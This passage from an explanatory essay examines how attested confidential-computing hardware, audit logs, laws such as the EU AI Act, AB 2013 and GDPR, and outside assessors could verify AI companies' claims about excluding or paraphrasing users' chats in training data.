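A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that keeps code and data confidential even if someone has compromised the rest of the machine. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), it can produce an attestation, a certificate that lets someone elsewhere verify exactly which program is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection extends to the chips that run large models. Miller explains that the provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, which anyone can compare with the certificate. Public logs keep old certificates, so an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day.

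A company could run its rewriting program inside such hardware. Chats would arrive encrypted, and only the published program could decrypt them. The program would read each user's setting, discard chats from users who had opted out, rewrite the rest, and release the rewrites without any link to an account. It could also sign the totals of chats received and rewrites released, so that an auditor could check them. This would resolve the conflict over the lineage record, because the auditor could verify that the program followed users' settings without anyone keeping a list of who wrote what.

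In October 2025, Google described a similar system it had built for analytics. The phones of users who have opted in encrypt data such as recording transcripts, and Google's servers can decrypt it only inside attested hardware. There, a language model sorts the transcripts into topics, and a differentially private program releases only noisy totals. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can check it. Like Clio's summaries, these totals would be poor training data for a chatbot.

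The company would have to extend the attestation to training to connect the rewrites to a model. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a framework that does this across ordinary processors and GPUs, using a fingerprint of the whole dataset that the software can update as records are added or removed. If the fingerprints matched, an auditor could confirm that the training set contained only the rewriter's output.

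OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sounds similar, but it would not show an auditor what OpenAI trains on. It looks for misuse across many conversations, such as someone spreading a request for malware over several sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the system for businesses whose prompts OpenAI promises not to keep. CBINEWS reported in 2026 that OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity, while the content stays with the customer or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the outlet that the hard part is verification, not building the system.

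OpenAI's Private Inference comes closer. The company began testing it with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system processes prompts in attested hardware that OpenAI can't see into. If that works, it would enforce the promise not to use the data, since a company that can't read a chat can't paraphrase it. But the test leaves out ordinary ChatGPT users, whose chats OpenAI trains on by default.

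Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its Mythos-class models, and The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that the company records every human review in a log that reviewers can't alter. Such a log could support a company's claim that it restricts access to the original data, if an outsider could read the log and it also covered automated access.

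Attestation covers only the data that passes through the hardware, and the company may hold other copies. It shows which program ran but not whether the program did its job well, so a rewriter that kept Dana's valve in its output would still get a valid certificate. Each update also changes the code that outsiders have to check. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists updates among the open challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, but argues that these tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone.

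The company also owns the machines. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server uses cheap equipment to steal the keys behind its attestations. This matters more here than in most uses of the hardware, because the company being audited owns the hardware. One of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected apparently ran only protected hardware, though Miller doesn't say how the secrets leaked.

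### Who can demand the evidence

Dana can't demand any of this. The laws that require companies to publish something about their training data reach paraphrases only in general terms.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template has separate headings for data from user interactions and synthetic data. Paraphrased chats arguably belong under both, but a company could list them only as synthetic. The summary is also too general to show whether a particular user's chats were left out. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents from these developers and evaluate their models, but it would do so to check compliance with the AI Act, not with a privacy promise.

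California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closer. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary that covers whether their datasets include personal information, whether and why they modified the data, and whether they used synthetic data generation. Paraphrasing is plainly a modification, but a company that regarded its paraphrases as deidentified could report that they contain no personal information, and the law gives users no right to check.

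Regulators can go much further. Under the GDPR, they can order a company to hand over information, audit it, and inspect equipment on its premises. A company couldn't withhold its paraphrases by calling them anonymous, because the regulator has to examine them to decide whether they are. In the United States, the FTC can compel companies to produce documents during an investigation, and its privacy settlements often require regular outside assessments for 20 years. These powers cover derived data, but someone first has to give the regulator a reason to investigate.

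The GDPR requires companies that process data for business customers to let those customers audit them, but in practice the customers usually get certificates. OpenAI, for example, displays badges for SOC 2 and for ISO standards on security, privacy and AI management. Auditors for such certificates examine a company's controls and procedures, which provides useful evidence about who can access the original chats, but they don't normally trace chats into training sets.

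Outside assessors have also begun working inside OpenAI. In November 2026 the company announced pilot assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessments don't cover users' data, but the arrangement gives assessors a secure place to work on site and a procedure for disputes, both of which an audit of training data would need.

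The White House accord of September 2026 could bring in more auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027. Unless those standards mention user data, auditors could meet the accord's requirements without examining any paraphrased data.

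The table matches each part of the company's claim with the best evidence for it.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Access needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted-out chats stayed out | Paired-fact test, with a second set in accounts that allow training; lineage records | The chatbot for the test; company records for the rest | The test covers only the planted accounts; the company may have copies it didn't log |
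| The company rewrote every other chat | Wording markers; attested rewriting; a training log that matches the rewriter's output | Answers or probabilities from the model; certificates and logs | Data may bypass the attested hardware |
| The rewrites hide identities and secrets | Attempts to identify a random sample of writers; planted designs | The rewriter's input and output | Rare failures escape a sample, and search agents keep improving |
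| The originals are gone or out of reach | Destroyed keys; access logs; fake passwords | Storage systems and logs | Nobody can rule out another copy |
| The model doesn't reveal the content | Questions about planted secrets; a comparison model trained without the chats | The chatbot; saved copies of the model for the comparison | A better attack or later training could bring out more |
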